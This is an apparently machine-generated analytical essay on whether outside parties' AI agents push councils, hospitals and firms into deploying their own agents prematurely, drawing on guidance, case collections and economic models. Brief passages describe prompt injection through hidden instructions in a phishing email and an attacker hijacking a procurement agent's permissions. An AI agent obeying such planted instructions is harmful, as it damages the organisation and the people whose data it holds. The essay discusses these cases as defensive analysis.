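# Defensive adoption: do other parties' AI agents push cautious organisations to deploy their own too early?

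## What defensive adoption means and how other parties' agents reach an organisation

Defensive adoption means taking up a technology mainly to avoid the losses that other parties' use of it causes, much as a litigant hires a lawyer because the other side has one. Attackers, applicants, customers, suppliers and rivals can all run AI agents that reach an organisation, even if it has decided to wait before deploying its own. This exposure may push careful organisations to deploy agents before they can control them.

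Wiltshire Council, in south-west England, faces a mild form of this pressure. Eichler (2026), in *Wiltshire Council turns to AI as complaints surge*, reported that the council received 783 formal complaints in 2025-26, 27% more than the year before and over twice the number four years earlier. Its complaints team also handled 2,384 service requests, a 40% rise. According to the council, more residents now draft their complaints with AI. The letters are often much longer, and some cite the wrong law or misunderstand a council's responsibilities, so officers have to work out what the actual grievance is. The council has begun using AI for administration to give officers more time to investigate, and it plans guidance on responsible use that keeps human judgement central.

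The figures don't establish that the council adopted AI because residents' use of it had put the complaints team under strain. Complaints were already rising a year earlier, when *Wiltshire Council sees annual complaints surge* (Lepone, 2025) put the total at 605, up 22% in a year, with roughly half of the increase coming from complaints about housing and other services. (Going from 605 to 783 is a rise of 29%, so the council has probably revised one of the counts.) The council has also adopted AI to help with paperwork, which is very different from having an agent handle complaints.

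### Agents, tools and readiness

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that plans, acts through tools and adjusts to the results with little human direction. A complaints agent would read the letter, look up the resident's file, decide what went wrong, issue the refund and write the reply. An outside agent is one run by somebody other than the organisation it reaches.

Many AI products do much less than an agent. A tool that flags suspicious medical certificates or sorts letters into piles hands its output to a person, who makes the decision and has a chance to catch errors before anything happens. An agent may already have made a payment or deleted a record in error by the time anyone looks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cybersecurity agencies, makes a similar distinction between generative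 AI, which produces material for people to use, and agentic AI, which plans and takes actions itself. Much of the evidence about organisations "adopting AI" under pressure concerns tools that only flag or sort, so it is weak evidence about agents.

Evidence about other parties' agents calls for the same caution. The largest collection of cases so far is by Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They count even an ordinary consumer chatbot with web search as an "agent". In 87% of their 84 cases, people use a language model to produce fluent legal text with little effort, and they nearly always handle the rest of the submission themselves. The paper reports no clear signs yet of agents that navigate government websites alone. Most of these submissions therefore come from people with a writing tool, and the cases are better evidence of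 what outside agents might do to an office than of what they have done.

Readiness means having the access limits, monitoring, human approval and recovery that an agent's task requires. Premature deployment means putting an agent into use before the organisation can limit, monitor and reverse what it does. Neither term depends on the outcome. A hospital that lets an agent rearrange appointments with no way to restore the old ones has deployed prematurely, even if nothing goes wrong for a year. Deploying prematurely can still be the better choice, even for a hospital that knows it is unready, if waiting would do more harm.

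### Four routes

Outside agents can harm an organisation by attacking it, sending it large volumes of material, bargaining against it, or lowering a rival's costs. The bargaining and rivalry examples in the table are invented for illustration.

| Route | Example | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Criminal and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyber operations | The organisation, and the people whose data or services it holds |
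| Volume | AI makes claims, complaints and applications cheap to write | Staff, taxpayers, and other applicants who wait longer |
| Bargaining | A supplier's agent outmanoeuvres a hospital's buyer at contract renewal | The hospital's budget; the supplier gains roughly what the hospital loses |
| Rivals' lower costs | An accountancy firm uses agents to prepare returns and cuts its fees | Owners and staff of the firm that waits; clients gain |

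The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. That evidence comes from security analyses by AI companies and concerns tools that assist attackers, so it doesn't establish how much of the work the AI did alone. A hospital can be a target without having any AI of its own, but deploying an agent can give attackers another way in. The six agencies describe an attacker who hides instructions in a phishing email to get an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A hospital without such an agent doesn't have that vulnerability, so a defensive purchase can add to the losses it was meant to prevent.

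High volumes of requests are a different problem, because most of the people sending them mean no harm. Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, argues that modern states run on procedures that are hard to use, often deliberately, and that this difficulty limits demand. Schmitz and colleagues divide the difficulty into learning the rules, complying with them and coping with the stress, all of which AI can reduce. Schmitz and colleagues also cite older evidence that easier submission brings in more requests: an app for reporting municipal problems in Boston raised reports by 33%. In Germany, some social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attribute most of a 55% rise in their 2025 caseload to AI-written claims, and some letters ran to over 4,000 pages. Thomas (2026), in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, reports that Newport City Council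 in Wales describes a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints. Freedman says employers face a similar flood of job applications.

In those surges, an office may get more requests or longer, more tangled ones, and the two need different responses. Schmitz and colleagues coded 60% of their cases as the first kind and 90% as the second, with half showing both. In either case, the office has to do the reading. A resident may save an evening by letting a chatbot write ten pages, and an officer then spends the morning finding the one paragraph that matters. This is an externality, an effect of one party's choice that falls on others. Some of the extra load is good for residents, since it includes people who finally claim what the law already owed them. A minority of the cases are hostile, such as mass challenges to voter rolls and fake medical certificates in Brazilian disability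 claims, and in these it is harder to tell high volume from an attack.

Claims management companies, which Schmitz and colleagues mention in passing, are a partial precedent for bargaining by agents. These firms have long submitted templated claims in bulk, for delayed flights for example, and kept a share of the payout. An agent could also argue back each time the airline refused, at almost no cost per round. The airline's loss is mostly someone else's gain. The same is true when a rival's costs fall, which hardly affects a council but could put a small firm out of business. Customers benefit from lower prices, so a government would have no obvious reason to protect the firm that waited, whereas it would have every reason to protect a hospital from ransomware. Both cases count as "losses from outside agents", so it matters who bears the loss in each.

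### What an organisation can do instead

An organisation under this sort of pressure has many options besides deploying its own agent. It can block traffic, as Japanese authorities did when they used internet addresses to block submissions to a public consultation. It can charge fees, which Australia has considered bringing back for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-generated ones. It can also cap the number of requests per person, though this doesn't limit the length of each request, which could be a 4,000-page letter. Such measures are quick to introduce and have worked in earlier surges, but they also keep out poorer and less confident people, and many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare claims.

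Organisations can also change their rules. Ceredigion County Council in Wales added a section on generative AI to its complaints policy, according to Wallace (2026), in *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints*. The section advises residents to verify AI text before they send it, because some complaints had cited laws that don't apply in Wales. The council also extended its time limit for acknowledging information requests from two working days to five, but the reason it gave was surges of requests about the same high-profile issue, not AI. Offices can also redesign the service, replacing an open text box with structured forms and identity checks, though that usually takes years.

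An organisation that receives more letters can hire more staff to handle them, if its budget allows. Ordinary security work, such as strong authentication, minimal access rights and a rehearsed incident plan, helps against attackers whether or not they use AI. An organisation can also buy a service, such as network monitoring from a security firm. This counts as waiting to deploy an agent only if the supplier isn't running one inside the buyer's systems, and a buyer may not know to ask.

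Governments responded explicitly to the surge in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They added friction in 14 cases, made small changes to the service in 13 and introduced AI tools in 21. The researchers think friction may well become the default, since it is the only thing an office can do at short notice, but AI tools have been the most common response in their cases so far. The great majority of those 21 were bounded tools that handle one step, such as summarising the sentiment of public comments. The cases are therefore some evidence of defensive adoption of AI in general, but very little evidence that organisations adopt agents defensively.

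### A yardstick for readiness

Judging whether a deployment is premature requires a standard that doesn't depend on how the deployment turns out. The best available is the six-agency guidance. CISA (2026), the United States' civilian cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May 2026 with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies recommend that organisations never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Each agent should have its own identity and only the privileges its task needs, with short-lived credentials for anything powerful. The agencies also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should first consider simpler fixes, including dropping a low-value process altogether.

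A human should approve any high-impact action, such as a system reset or the deletion of critical records, before the agent takes it. People must decide in advance which actions are high-impact, so that the agent doesn't judge for itself when to ask. The agencies also want organisations to be able to roll an agent back to a version known to behave well, and to classify its actions by how easily someone can undo them. Organisations should deploy agents in phases, granting more autonomy only after continued evaluation and withdrawing it after failures.

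In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a company puts an agent in charge of procurement approvals and, to save trouble, gives it access to its financial systems, email and contracts. Nobody reviews the permissions after launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Granting such broad access is the kind of shortcut that an organisation in a hurry would take.

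The agencies' guidance is a limited test of whether a deployment is premature. It sets no numerical thresholds, so two assessors could disagree about the same deployment. Its recommendations are about security, so a council could satisfy all of them while its agent gave residents bad answers. The rule about low-risk tasks is also very strict. An agent that disconnects infected machines during an attack fails it almost by definition, however good the controls, so most agents bought to defend against attackers would count as premature. It seems fairer to record separately whether the controls exist and whether the task is low-risk, and to call a deployment premature only if controls are missing. Finally, the agencies don't estimate what an organisation might lose by waiting, so their guidance can help to show that it wasn't ready, but not that it should have waited.

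### Three links to test

The claim that outside agents push cautious organisations into deploying too early combines three claims: that outside agents cause losses, that those losses cause deployment, and that the deployment is premature. People often present evidence for one as if it supported the others.

Showing that outside agents cause losses requires separate measures of the losses and of agent use. Complaints to Ceredigion County Council fell by 32% to 187 in 2025-26, Wallace (2026) reported in *Ceredigion County Council complaints fall, but FOI response times lag*, while the council was reporting a rise in AI-assisted complaints. The periods may not match exactly, and fewer but worse letters could still mean more work; the complaints and information team grew from four officers to six. But AI use and complaint totals can't be inferred from each other. Complaints about Wiltshire to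 the national ombudsman rose 32%, against 33% across the country, which fits AI use about as well as it fits worsening services. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in their own evidence. They collected only cases where somebody had already blamed AI, just 25 of the 84 have figures over time, and some of the surges they chart began before ChatGPT existed.

Testing the claim that losses cause deployment requires a comparison with similar organisations that are less exposed, because organisations also adopt AI for reasons unrelated to outside agents, such as saving money. Suppose agent use rose from 5% to 25% among heavily exposed councils, and from 5% to 20% among otherwise similar councils with little exposure. Exposure would account for about 5 points of the 20-point rise. A researcher might compare offices that accept free text of any length with offices that use structured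 forms and identity checks, since Schmitz and colleagues expect the latter to suffer less. But an office with modern forms probably also differs in its willingness to adopt AI. There may also be diversion, meaning protection that moves a loss to another organisation without reducing the total. If one office's fees send claimants to its neighbour, the neighbour is no longer a reliable comparison. It helps to know whether the agent was deployed after the surge, what else managers considered, and why they turned it down.

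Showing that a deployment was premature requires checking what the organisation could limit, monitor and reverse on the day the agent went live. A later accident doesn't prove that it was premature, and neither does a manager's feeling of having been rushed. Organisations less exposed to outside agents provide a comparison. If they deploy with the same controls missing, haste is general, and outside agents may explain why some organisations deployed at all but not why they deployed without those controls.

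## Models of when to adopt if others' adoption makes waiting costly

Whether an unready organisation should deploy an AI agent depends partly on what outside agents cost it while it waits. Suppose it loses L pounds a month to outside agents, its own agent would remove a share r of that loss, and it will be ready in T months. Deploying now saves r × L × T but adds an expected cost of failure, F, because the organisation is unready. Early deployment pays if r × L × T exceeds F.

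In an invented example, a council's agent would halve the council's losses to outside agents (r = 0.5), the council needs nine months to get ready, and F is £300,000. If outside agents cost the council £40,000 a month, deploying early saves £180,000, which is less than F, so it should wait. At £80,000 a month the saving is £360,000 and it should deploy, although its controls are no better. If the council then joins a shared filter that cuts the £80,000 by 60%, its monthly loss falls to £32,000 and the saving to £144,000, so it should wait again.

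The break-even loss is about £66,700 a month, so a much weaker filter that removed only a fifth of the £80,000 would be enough to justify waiting. Getting ready in seven months instead of nine would also be enough, because the agent would then save only £280,000. A structured complaints form that removed 30% of the losses would have the same effect, reducing the agent's saving to £252,000. A manager who compares the agent with doing nothing, rather than with the form, will deploy too often.

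F is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. It has to account for the new ways for attackers to get in that an agent creates, and a council that has never run an agent has little to base a figure on.

### What waiting can teach

The rule also ignores what the council might learn by waiting. Suppose the monthly loss is still £80,000, but F is equally likely to be £100,000 or £500,000, which still averages £300,000. News from councils that already run agents will show which within a month. Deploying today gains £60,000 on average (£360,000 less £300,000). Waiting a month forfeits £40,000 of savings, but the council can then deploy if F turns out to be low, gaining £220,000, and hold off if it turns out to be high, for an average gain of £110,000. Waiting a month is therefore better by £50,000, even though the simple rule favours deploying. Deploying at once would be the better choice only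 if the monthly loss exceeded £100,000.

Economists call this advantage the option value of waiting. McDonald and Siegel's 1986 paper is part of the literature on irreversible investments whose value changes unpredictably. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe 2002) surveys how economists have applied such reasoning to new technology. When a firm can adopt only once, the technology has to be worth more than a plain comparison of expected costs and benefits would require. In an early model by Jensen that Hoppe describes, a firm starts with an estimate of the chance that a technology is profitable, revises it with each piece of news, and adopts once the estimate passes a threshold. Firms that are better at gathering information set a stricter threshold, so they tend to adopt later. Weiss found some support for this among makers of printed circuit boards, so late adoption may be a sign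 that a firm is well informed.

The option value of waiting depends on how hard a deployment is to reverse. If the council could switch its agent off and restore everything the agent had changed, a trial would do little lasting harm and waiting would be worth less. An unready organisation may be unable to reverse a deployment this way, so it has more to gain from waiting to learn.

Other organisations' adoption can even make waiting more attractive, because it shows how good the technology is. In a model by Mariotti, also in Hoppe's survey, the first adopter reveals the technology's true quality to everyone else. Each firm would therefore rather another went first, and there is some chance that none ever adopts. Firms do sometimes take years to adopt good technologies. The basic oxygen furnace, a major advance, was available to steelmakers from 1949, but the first major American producer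 waited until 1964 to adopt it. Outside agents put organisations that wait at a greater disadvantage, but other organisations' experience with agents gives them more to learn by waiting, so the net effect could be to speed up adoption or to delay it.

### Moving a loss or removing it

The examples so far have one organisation choosing alone. When two are choosing, it matters a great deal what happens to the loss that an agent saves its owner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two hospitals each lose 100 to outside agents if both deploy agents of their own or neither does. If only one deploys, 50 of its loss moves to the other, perhaps because attackers go for the easier target. Deploying before it is ready adds 30 to a hospital's own loss.

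If the other hospital waits, deploying cuts a hospital's loss from 100 to 80, because it shifts 50 to the other hospital and adds 30 from the deployment itself. If the other hospital deploys, deploying cuts the loss from 150 to 130. Each hospital does better by deploying whatever the other does, so both deploy. The shifted losses then cancel out, and each hospital loses 130 instead of the 100 it would have lost if both had waited.

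If the agent removes the 50 instead of moving it, a hospital that deploys loses 80 and one that waits loses 100, whatever the other does. Both again deploy before they are ready, but this time they are better off than if both had waited.

| | Agent moves 50 of the loss | Agent removes 50 of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 100 each | 100 each |
| One deploys | 80 for the deployer, 150 for the other | 80 for the deployer, 100 for the other |
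| Both deploy | 130 each | 80 each |

Deploying with the same missing controls is a trap in one column and a good decision in the other. The hospital can't tell which from its own accounts, because deploying saves it 20 in either case. A vendor's case study reporting that losses fell after a customer bought an agent would also look the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires evidence of what happened to the neighbours' losses, which organisations seldom collect about each other.

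Most real agents would probably move some of the loss to the neighbour and remove some. If the agent moves m of the 50 it saves its owner and removes the rest, two hospitals that both deploy lose 80 + m each, which is worse than waiting once m exceeds 20, or 40% of the saving. The trap is less likely if failure does less damage: if deploying unready lost a hospital only 10, m would have to exceed 40. If the agent also reduced the neighbour's loss, for instance by finding a flaw in software that both hospitals run, a hospital might instead wait when it should deploy, because it ignores the benefit to its neighbour.

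In the first column, the extra loss comes entirely from the 30 that each hospital loses by deploying agents that aren't ready. If both deployed ready agents at no extra cost, each would lose 100, the same as if neither had deployed. Agreeing to wait would avoid the loss of 30, but either hospital could save 20 by breaking the agreement, so the penalty for breaking it would have to exceed 20. If agents remove losses, the same agreement would leave both hospitals worse off.

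The total gains and losses also change if people outside the game benefit. When an accountancy firm cuts its fees to win clients from a rival, the clients gain, even though both firms may be caught in a trap. The hospitals' attackers don't respond with more effort or better tools in this model, whereas attackers do in models of contests between attacker and defender.

### Racing to be first

The hospitals choose once, and neither gains by moving a month before the other, but in many markets timing matters. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms that can each adopt a technology early to get ahead of the other. It shows that the threat of being preempted can eliminate the advantage of being first.

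A simpler invented example has the same logic. Two insurers want a contract worth 60, which goes to the first with an agent handling claims. Deploying costs 90 today and 10 less each month as the insurers get ready, so from month nine it costs nothing. A lone insurer would wait until month nine and gain the full 60. With a rival, waiting that long is unsafe because the rival could deploy in month eight, pay 10 and still gain 50. Each insurer has a reason to deploy a month before the other until month three, when deploying costs 60 and the winner loses everything it would have gained by waiting.

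In the original model, the second firm eventually adopts too, and the first adopts so early that adopting first is no more profitable than adopting second. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) sets out the conditions: the cost of adopting falls over time, the first adopter gains more than the second, and adoption by one firm never raises the other's revenue. The firms also can't commit to an adoption date in advance. In an earlier model by Reinganum, which Hoppe describes, firms can commit to a date, and the first adopter keeps its advantage because no rival preempts it.

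Firms can avoid a race even without binding promises. If adopting together at a late date leaves each firm at least as well off as the best it could do by going first, late joint adoption is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone. Steg identifies further equilibria in which two firms plan on a late joint date, but each thinks there is a small chance at every moment that the other will adopt first. With more than two firms, the two-firm reasoning can fail. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, show that adoption dates can then cluster, so either a race or a shared shock may cause a burst of deployments.

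A low chance of success can also stop the race. In Hoppe's own model, which the survey includes, neither firm knows whether the technology works until one of them adopts it. The firms race to adopt if success is likely enough; otherwise, each prefers to let the other go first. Near the threshold between racing and waiting, a slightly worse technology can leave both firms better off because it ends the race. By the same reasoning, news that agents had become more reliable could start a race among firms that had been content to wait.

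Evidence on whether real firms behave like this is mixed. Hoppe cites Genesove's study of American daily newspapers' adoption of offset presses in the 1960s. A paper whose only rival had left the market was less likely to adopt the new press, as one would expect if rivalry speeds up adoption. But Karshenas and Stoneman studied computer-controlled machine tools in Britain and found little sign that a firm's place in the order of adoption mattered.

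Pre-emption requires an advantage to being first, which many organisations facing outside agents don't have. An insurer or a software firm that deploys first might win customers and keep them. A council with too many complaints gains nothing by deploying a complaints agent before a neighbouring council does, and would learn something by going second. The model therefore fits public offices much less well than it fits firms whose rivals' costs are falling.

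### When harm to those who wait becomes pressure

Others' adoption adds to the pressure to deploy only if it widens the gap between how adopters and non-adopters fare. In the trap described above, a hospital that waits loses an extra 50 when its neighbour deploys, but it gains 20 from deploying whether or not the neighbour does. The neighbour's choice therefore hurts it without giving it any further reason to deploy. In the waiting rule, the agent removes a share of the loss, so a bigger loss raises the gain from deploying.

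Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2015), in *Equilibrium Fast Trading*, model a market in which financial institutions can pay for fast connections that help them find trades and give them market information before slower traders get it. A slow trader is then more likely to buy from someone who already knows that the price is about to fall. Institutions ignore this harm to others when they invest, so they invest too much.

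An earlier version, *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2011), works out when one institution's investment encourages another's. Fast institutions make a profit of φ per market and slow ones make ψ. An institution active in n markets pays the fixed cost C of becoming fast if n × (φ − ψ) is at least C, so large institutions invest first. As more become fast, prices move further against everyone who trades, and both φ and ψ fall. When few institutions are fast, the fast ones trade more often than the slow ones, so φ falls more than ψ and others have less reason to invest.

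As more institutions become fast, the fast ones become choosier and trade only when the news and their own needs point the same way. If slow institutions can still find a trade more than half the time, they trade more often than the fast ones and bear more of the harm. The gap between the two groups widens, and investments become strategic complements, meaning that each institution gains more from investing when others invest more. Slow traders are harmed in both cases, but the harm encourages investment only in this second one.

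When adoption decisions are complements, adoption by some institutions can lead others to adopt. In one numerical example from Biais and colleagues, where slow institutions find a trade 90% of the time, three outcomes are possible at the same costs: nobody invests, 28.5% invest or everybody does. Each institution does best to stay slow if it expects the others to stay slow, and to be fast if it expects them all to be fast. In an example like this one, the model's best outcome is that nobody invests, but all the institutions could still end up investing, even if each chose correctly given what it expected.

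A small change to the hospitals' numbers has the same effect. Suppose a lone deployer saves only 20 before paying the 30, while the hospital that waits still loses an extra 50. A hospital that deploys alone now loses 110, compared with 100 if both wait, so neither wants to go first. But if one expects the other to deploy, it will deploy too, because it then loses 130 rather than 150. The outcome is stable if both wait or if both deploy, and which one happens depends on what each expects the other to do. An agreement to wait needs no penalty, because a hospital that trusts the other to keep it has no reason to break it.

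Organisation theorists call such self-reinforcing adoption a bandwagon. Abrahamson and Rosenkopf (1993) distinguish bandwagons driven by fear of looking out of step from those driven by fear of losing ground to competitors. The first kind can occur even if other parties' agents cause the adopter no losses. A hospital board, for example, may buy an agent because other boards have, then describe the purchase as defensive. A rise in adoption that follows other organisations' adoption is therefore weak evidence of defensive adoption without separate evidence of losses.

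In the trading model, fast connections also help institutions find worthwhile trades, so Biais and colleagues conclude that a complete ban is worse than offering two kinds of market, one open to fast traders and one closed to them. A single market with a tax on investment in fast connections does better still. How far these results apply to AI agents depends on whether agents bring a similar mix of useful work and harm to others.

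### An AI arms race in theory

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models AI use as an arms race, though among individual workers rather than organisations. Workers who hand their thinking to AI produce more now but lose some of their ability to check or redo the work later. A worker whose output falls below the average incurs a penalty proportional to the shortfall. When some workers use more AI, the average rises and the others have to use more to keep up. Meng calls this an arms-race externality and concludes that people use more AI than is good for them collectively. Meng proposes a tax to address this and two other harms, the risk of widespread AI failure and the loss of society's capacity to check AI's work.

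The arms-race part of this argument is weaker than it appears from the conclusion. Since all the workers are alike, they all produce the average and nobody is penalised. Meng then solves each worker's choice as if the penalty were zero, so the pressure to keep up doesn't increase anyone's AI use in the solution. The planner's calculation of what is best for everyone also has no penalty, yet the tax includes a charge for the race. The other two harms could still make AI use excessive.

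The intuition can still hold in part. A worker exactly at the average who cuts back on AI loses output and incurs a penalty, while one who uses more only gains output. This asymmetry can keep everyone using more AI than they would without the penalty, if each expects the others to do the same. That would be another bandwagon, and the amount of AI use would depend on expectations that the model doesn't determine.

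A race is easier to establish when the number of prizes is fixed, because one competitor's gain must come at another's expense, as in the hospitals' trap. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models research assistants competing for a fixed number of places on doctoral programmes. When AI improves everyone's work, more applicants have strong records, so each strong record brings a smaller chance of a place. The assistants can end up worse off even though they are more productive.

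### Changing the selection rule instead

In *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, Qian and Yu (2026) study how an employer should choose among applicants who can use AI to polish their materials. They conclude that the employer should change what it pays attention to. Their model is a counterexample to the idea that when others race to adopt AI, an organisation has to adopt its own.

Each applicant in the model has three characteristics. The first is observable quality, which summarises credentials and work history and which the employer can see. The second is latent quality, the other attributes that matter for the job. The employer can't see this, so it asks for reports such as cover letters and take-home assignments. The third is manipulation ability, which is useless in the job but reduces the effort it takes to exaggerate in these reports. The employer announces its hiring rule first,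 and applicants then decide how much to exaggerate.

A strong letter may come from a good applicant or from one who is good at producing letters. Qian and Yu prove a limit on how well any hiring rule can separate the two. In their comparison, two applicants have the same credentials, but one has higher latent quality and the other has more manipulation ability. The limit on how much likelier the better applicant is to get the job depends on the quality gap divided by the ability gap. If the limit rises with the square of that ratio, a quality gap of 1 and an ability gap of 2 give an advantage of at most 25 percentage points. With an ability gap of 10, the advantage is at most 1 point. As manipulation ability spreads out, letters become less useful for selection and the best rule approaches hiring on observable quality alone, which Qian and Yu call strategic feature collapse.

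The result depends on differences between applicants. If a chatbot makes exaggeration easier for all applicants by the same amount, the employer can ask for stronger letters and learn about as much as before. Letters become useless when some applicants can exaggerate far more easily than others with the same credentials, perhaps because they have better tools or more skill with them.

Hiring on credentials alone misses good people with thin records. Qian and Yu therefore propose two tracks. Applicants whose observable quality is above a cutoff get the job directly and submit no report. Some of those below it can submit a report, which must meet a standard that the employer adjusts to their credentials. The employer sets this standard so high that even the ablest exaggerators can't reach it unless their latent quality is also high. It also raises the cutoff for direct hiring slightly to make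 room for those who meet the standard.

No other rule, however complicated, does appreciably better once manipulation ability varies widely, but the gain over using credentials alone is small. In one of the paper's examples, hiring on credentials alone produces a value of 1.375, and the second track adds roughly 0.01 divided by the spread in manipulation ability. At a spread of 10, that is a gain of less than 0.1%, so an employer might reasonably decide that the second track isn't worth running.

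The employer may also keep asking for letters that no longer help it. If it cares only about whom it hires, and would hire the same people without letters, it has no reason to stop requiring them. Qian and Yu construct a case in which the cost of the letters approaches the value of the job to the people who get it. Dropping the requirement in that case would spare applicants the cost without changing who gets hired.

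The model has gaps that matter for defensive adoption. It omits the staff time spent reading applications, which is what makes a flood of them a problem, though ignoring cover letters would presumably save some of that time. The employer also can't buy an agent to do the reading, so the model shows that a workable alternative to buying one exists, but doesn't show which of the two employers would choose. Finally, the model assumes that among people with the same credentials, manipulation ability is unrelated to latent quality. Qian and Yu cite evidence that AI writing help benefits weaker writers and lower-quality applicants most, which would violate that assumption.

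Relying on credentials also shifts some of the loss to people who lack them. Qian and Yu describe a concurrent paper by Ashlagi and colleagues in which AI makes application materials less informative, so the firm gives more weight to experience and may reject inexperienced applicants who would have done the job well. A fairly cheap extra assessment between the application and the full evaluation can give some of them another chance.

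## Models of AI investment by attackers and defenders

Attackers learn to evade defences, which makes those defences worth less to their owners. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this as a contest in which an attacker and a defender each choose how much to invest in AI.

### Stronger attacks and weaker defences

In Bono's model, the chance that an attack succeeds is

q = q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)]

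Here q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI, and h is the strength of the attack, which starts at 1 and rises as the attacker invests in AI. The defender's investment in AI is d, and s scales the benefit of that investment. δ is the effectiveness of the defender's AI, which falls as the attacker invests.

The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger whether or not the defender has any AI. It also makes any AI the defender has less effective, for instance by evading a detector or flooding the system that sorts alerts. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

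As an invented example, suppose q₀ is 20% and δs starts at 2. The attacker can buy AI that makes attacks 1.5 times as strong and halves the effectiveness of the defender's AI.

| Defender's AI | Chance of a breach, attacker without AI | Chance of a breach, attacker with AI | Attacker's gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (d = 0) | 20.0% | 27.3% | 7.3 points |
| Moderate (d = 1) | 7.7% | 15.8% | 8.1 points |
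| Heavy (d = 4) | 2.7% | 7.0% | 4.3 points |

In this model, more defence always makes the organisation safer. But a moderate defence also raises the attacker's gain from AI, because the attacker can use AI to weaken that defence. A heavy defence lowers the gain again, because most attacks fail even with AI. Bono finds the same rise and fall when the discount is neither very shallow nor very steep. By this logic, defenders who bought AI early may have given attackers a reason to start using it. Bono thinks this no longer matters, because AI now costs attackers almost nothing to adopt and they will use it whatever defenders do.

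A stronger attacker doesn't necessarily push the defender into buying AI. In the example, a small first investment cuts the chance of a breach at a rate of 32 percentage points per unit if the attacker has no AI, but only about 20 points if the attacker has some. Suppose a unit costs as much as the organisation expects to lose from 25 points of breach risk. It would then buy some AI if the attacker had none, but no AI if the attacker had some, even though the attacker's AI raises its risk from 20% to 27.3%. In the cases that Bono plots, the defender always responds to more attacker AI with more of its own, but under the formula it could also respond with less. As with the slow traders in the fast-trading model, a bigger loss doesn't always mean a bigger gain from investing.

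### What delay costs

In Bono's model, an organisation that waits to invest doesn't fall permanently behind, as long as the contest between attacker and defender has only one equilibrium. Each side keeps adjusting its investment towards the best response to the other, and both end up at the same levels wherever they started. Until it reaches those levels, an organisation that invests late faces a higher chance of a breach, so it loses more.

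If the chances in the table are annual and a breach costs £1 million, an organisation facing AI-equipped attackers can expect to lose about £115,000 by putting off the moderate defence for a year, less what it saves by not paying for the AI. It can weigh this against the expected cost of deploying before it is ready. The insurers racing for a contract were in a very different position, because the one that came second lost the whole prize.

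Bono proves that there is at most one equilibrium in which both sides invest, provided the attacker's AI doesn't wear the defence down too quickly. The proof doesn't rule out equilibria in which one side invests nothing, and very fragile defences could produce several equilibria. If there are several, starting early or late might decide where the contest ends. The model also leaves out permanent damage, but a breach can put a small firm out of business before it reaches the later equilibrium, and a hospital can't recall leaked patient records.

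The model's most important gap on the question of premature deployment is that it treats AI investment only as a quantity, each unit of which costs the same and lowers the chance of a breach. It leaves out losses from an unready defender's mistakes, such as an agent that deletes records or obeys instructions hidden in an email. Because the result on delay includes only the losses from waiting, it can't show that an organisation should deploy before it is ready.

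### Linking warning signals

Most organisations have many places to attack, such as email, laptops, cloud accounts and connections to suppliers. Bono calls these attack surfaces and asks how their number affects the contest. The measure is a ratio: how much a little more AI for the attacker raises the chance of a breach, divided by how much a little more for the defender lowers it. Before either side has invested, the ratio is

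R₀ = αN^ρ / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How quickly the attacker's first investment in AI strengthens attacks | 1 |
| N | Number of attack surfaces | 10 |
| ρ | How far the defender's capacity to process warning signals thins out as surfaces are added, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a fixed capacity split between them) | 1 |
| δ₀ | Effectiveness of the defender's AI before the attacker adapts | δ₀s = 2 |
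| s | Breadth of the warning signals that the defender can use | δ₀s = 2 |
| γ | How much a signal from one surface helps detection on the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully) | 0, 0.5 or 1 |

A unit of AI helps the attacker more than the defender if R₀ is above 1, and the defender more if it is below 1. With these numbers, R₀ is 5 if the defender links no signals (γ = 0), about 0.91 at γ = 0.5 and 0.5 if it links them fully (γ = 1). It falls below 1 once γ exceeds about 0.44. Linking signals helps because a security team may dismiss an odd login and an odd email when it looks at them separately, but recognise an attack when it sees them together.

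Linking surfaces matters more when there are more of them. Increasing the number of surfaces from 10 to 100 raises R₀ to 50 without links but leaves it at 0.5 with full links. If the defender's capacity to process signals grew in step with the number of surfaces (ρ = 0), R₀ would be 0.5 even without links. Bono expects ρ to be close to 1 when analysts' attention limits processing and closer to 0 when automated systems do the processing.

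The defender may still lose when R₀ is below 1, because R₀ compares only small investments at the very start and measures them in units of AI use, which may cost the two sides different amounts. The defender's advantage can also disappear quickly. On a single surface where R₀ is 0.5, if the attacker's first AI weakens the defence at the same proportional rate as it strengthens attacks, the ratio rises to 2.5 once the defender has invested one unit.

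Under the formula, having fewer surfaces also lowers R₀, and this requires no agent. Without links, closing eight of the ten surfaces would cut R₀ from 5 to 1. An agent that gives attackers another way in counts as an eleventh surface and raises R₀ to 5.5. Bono takes the amount of linking as given and doesn't model its cost, so the paper can't establish whether linking is better value than closing old systems.

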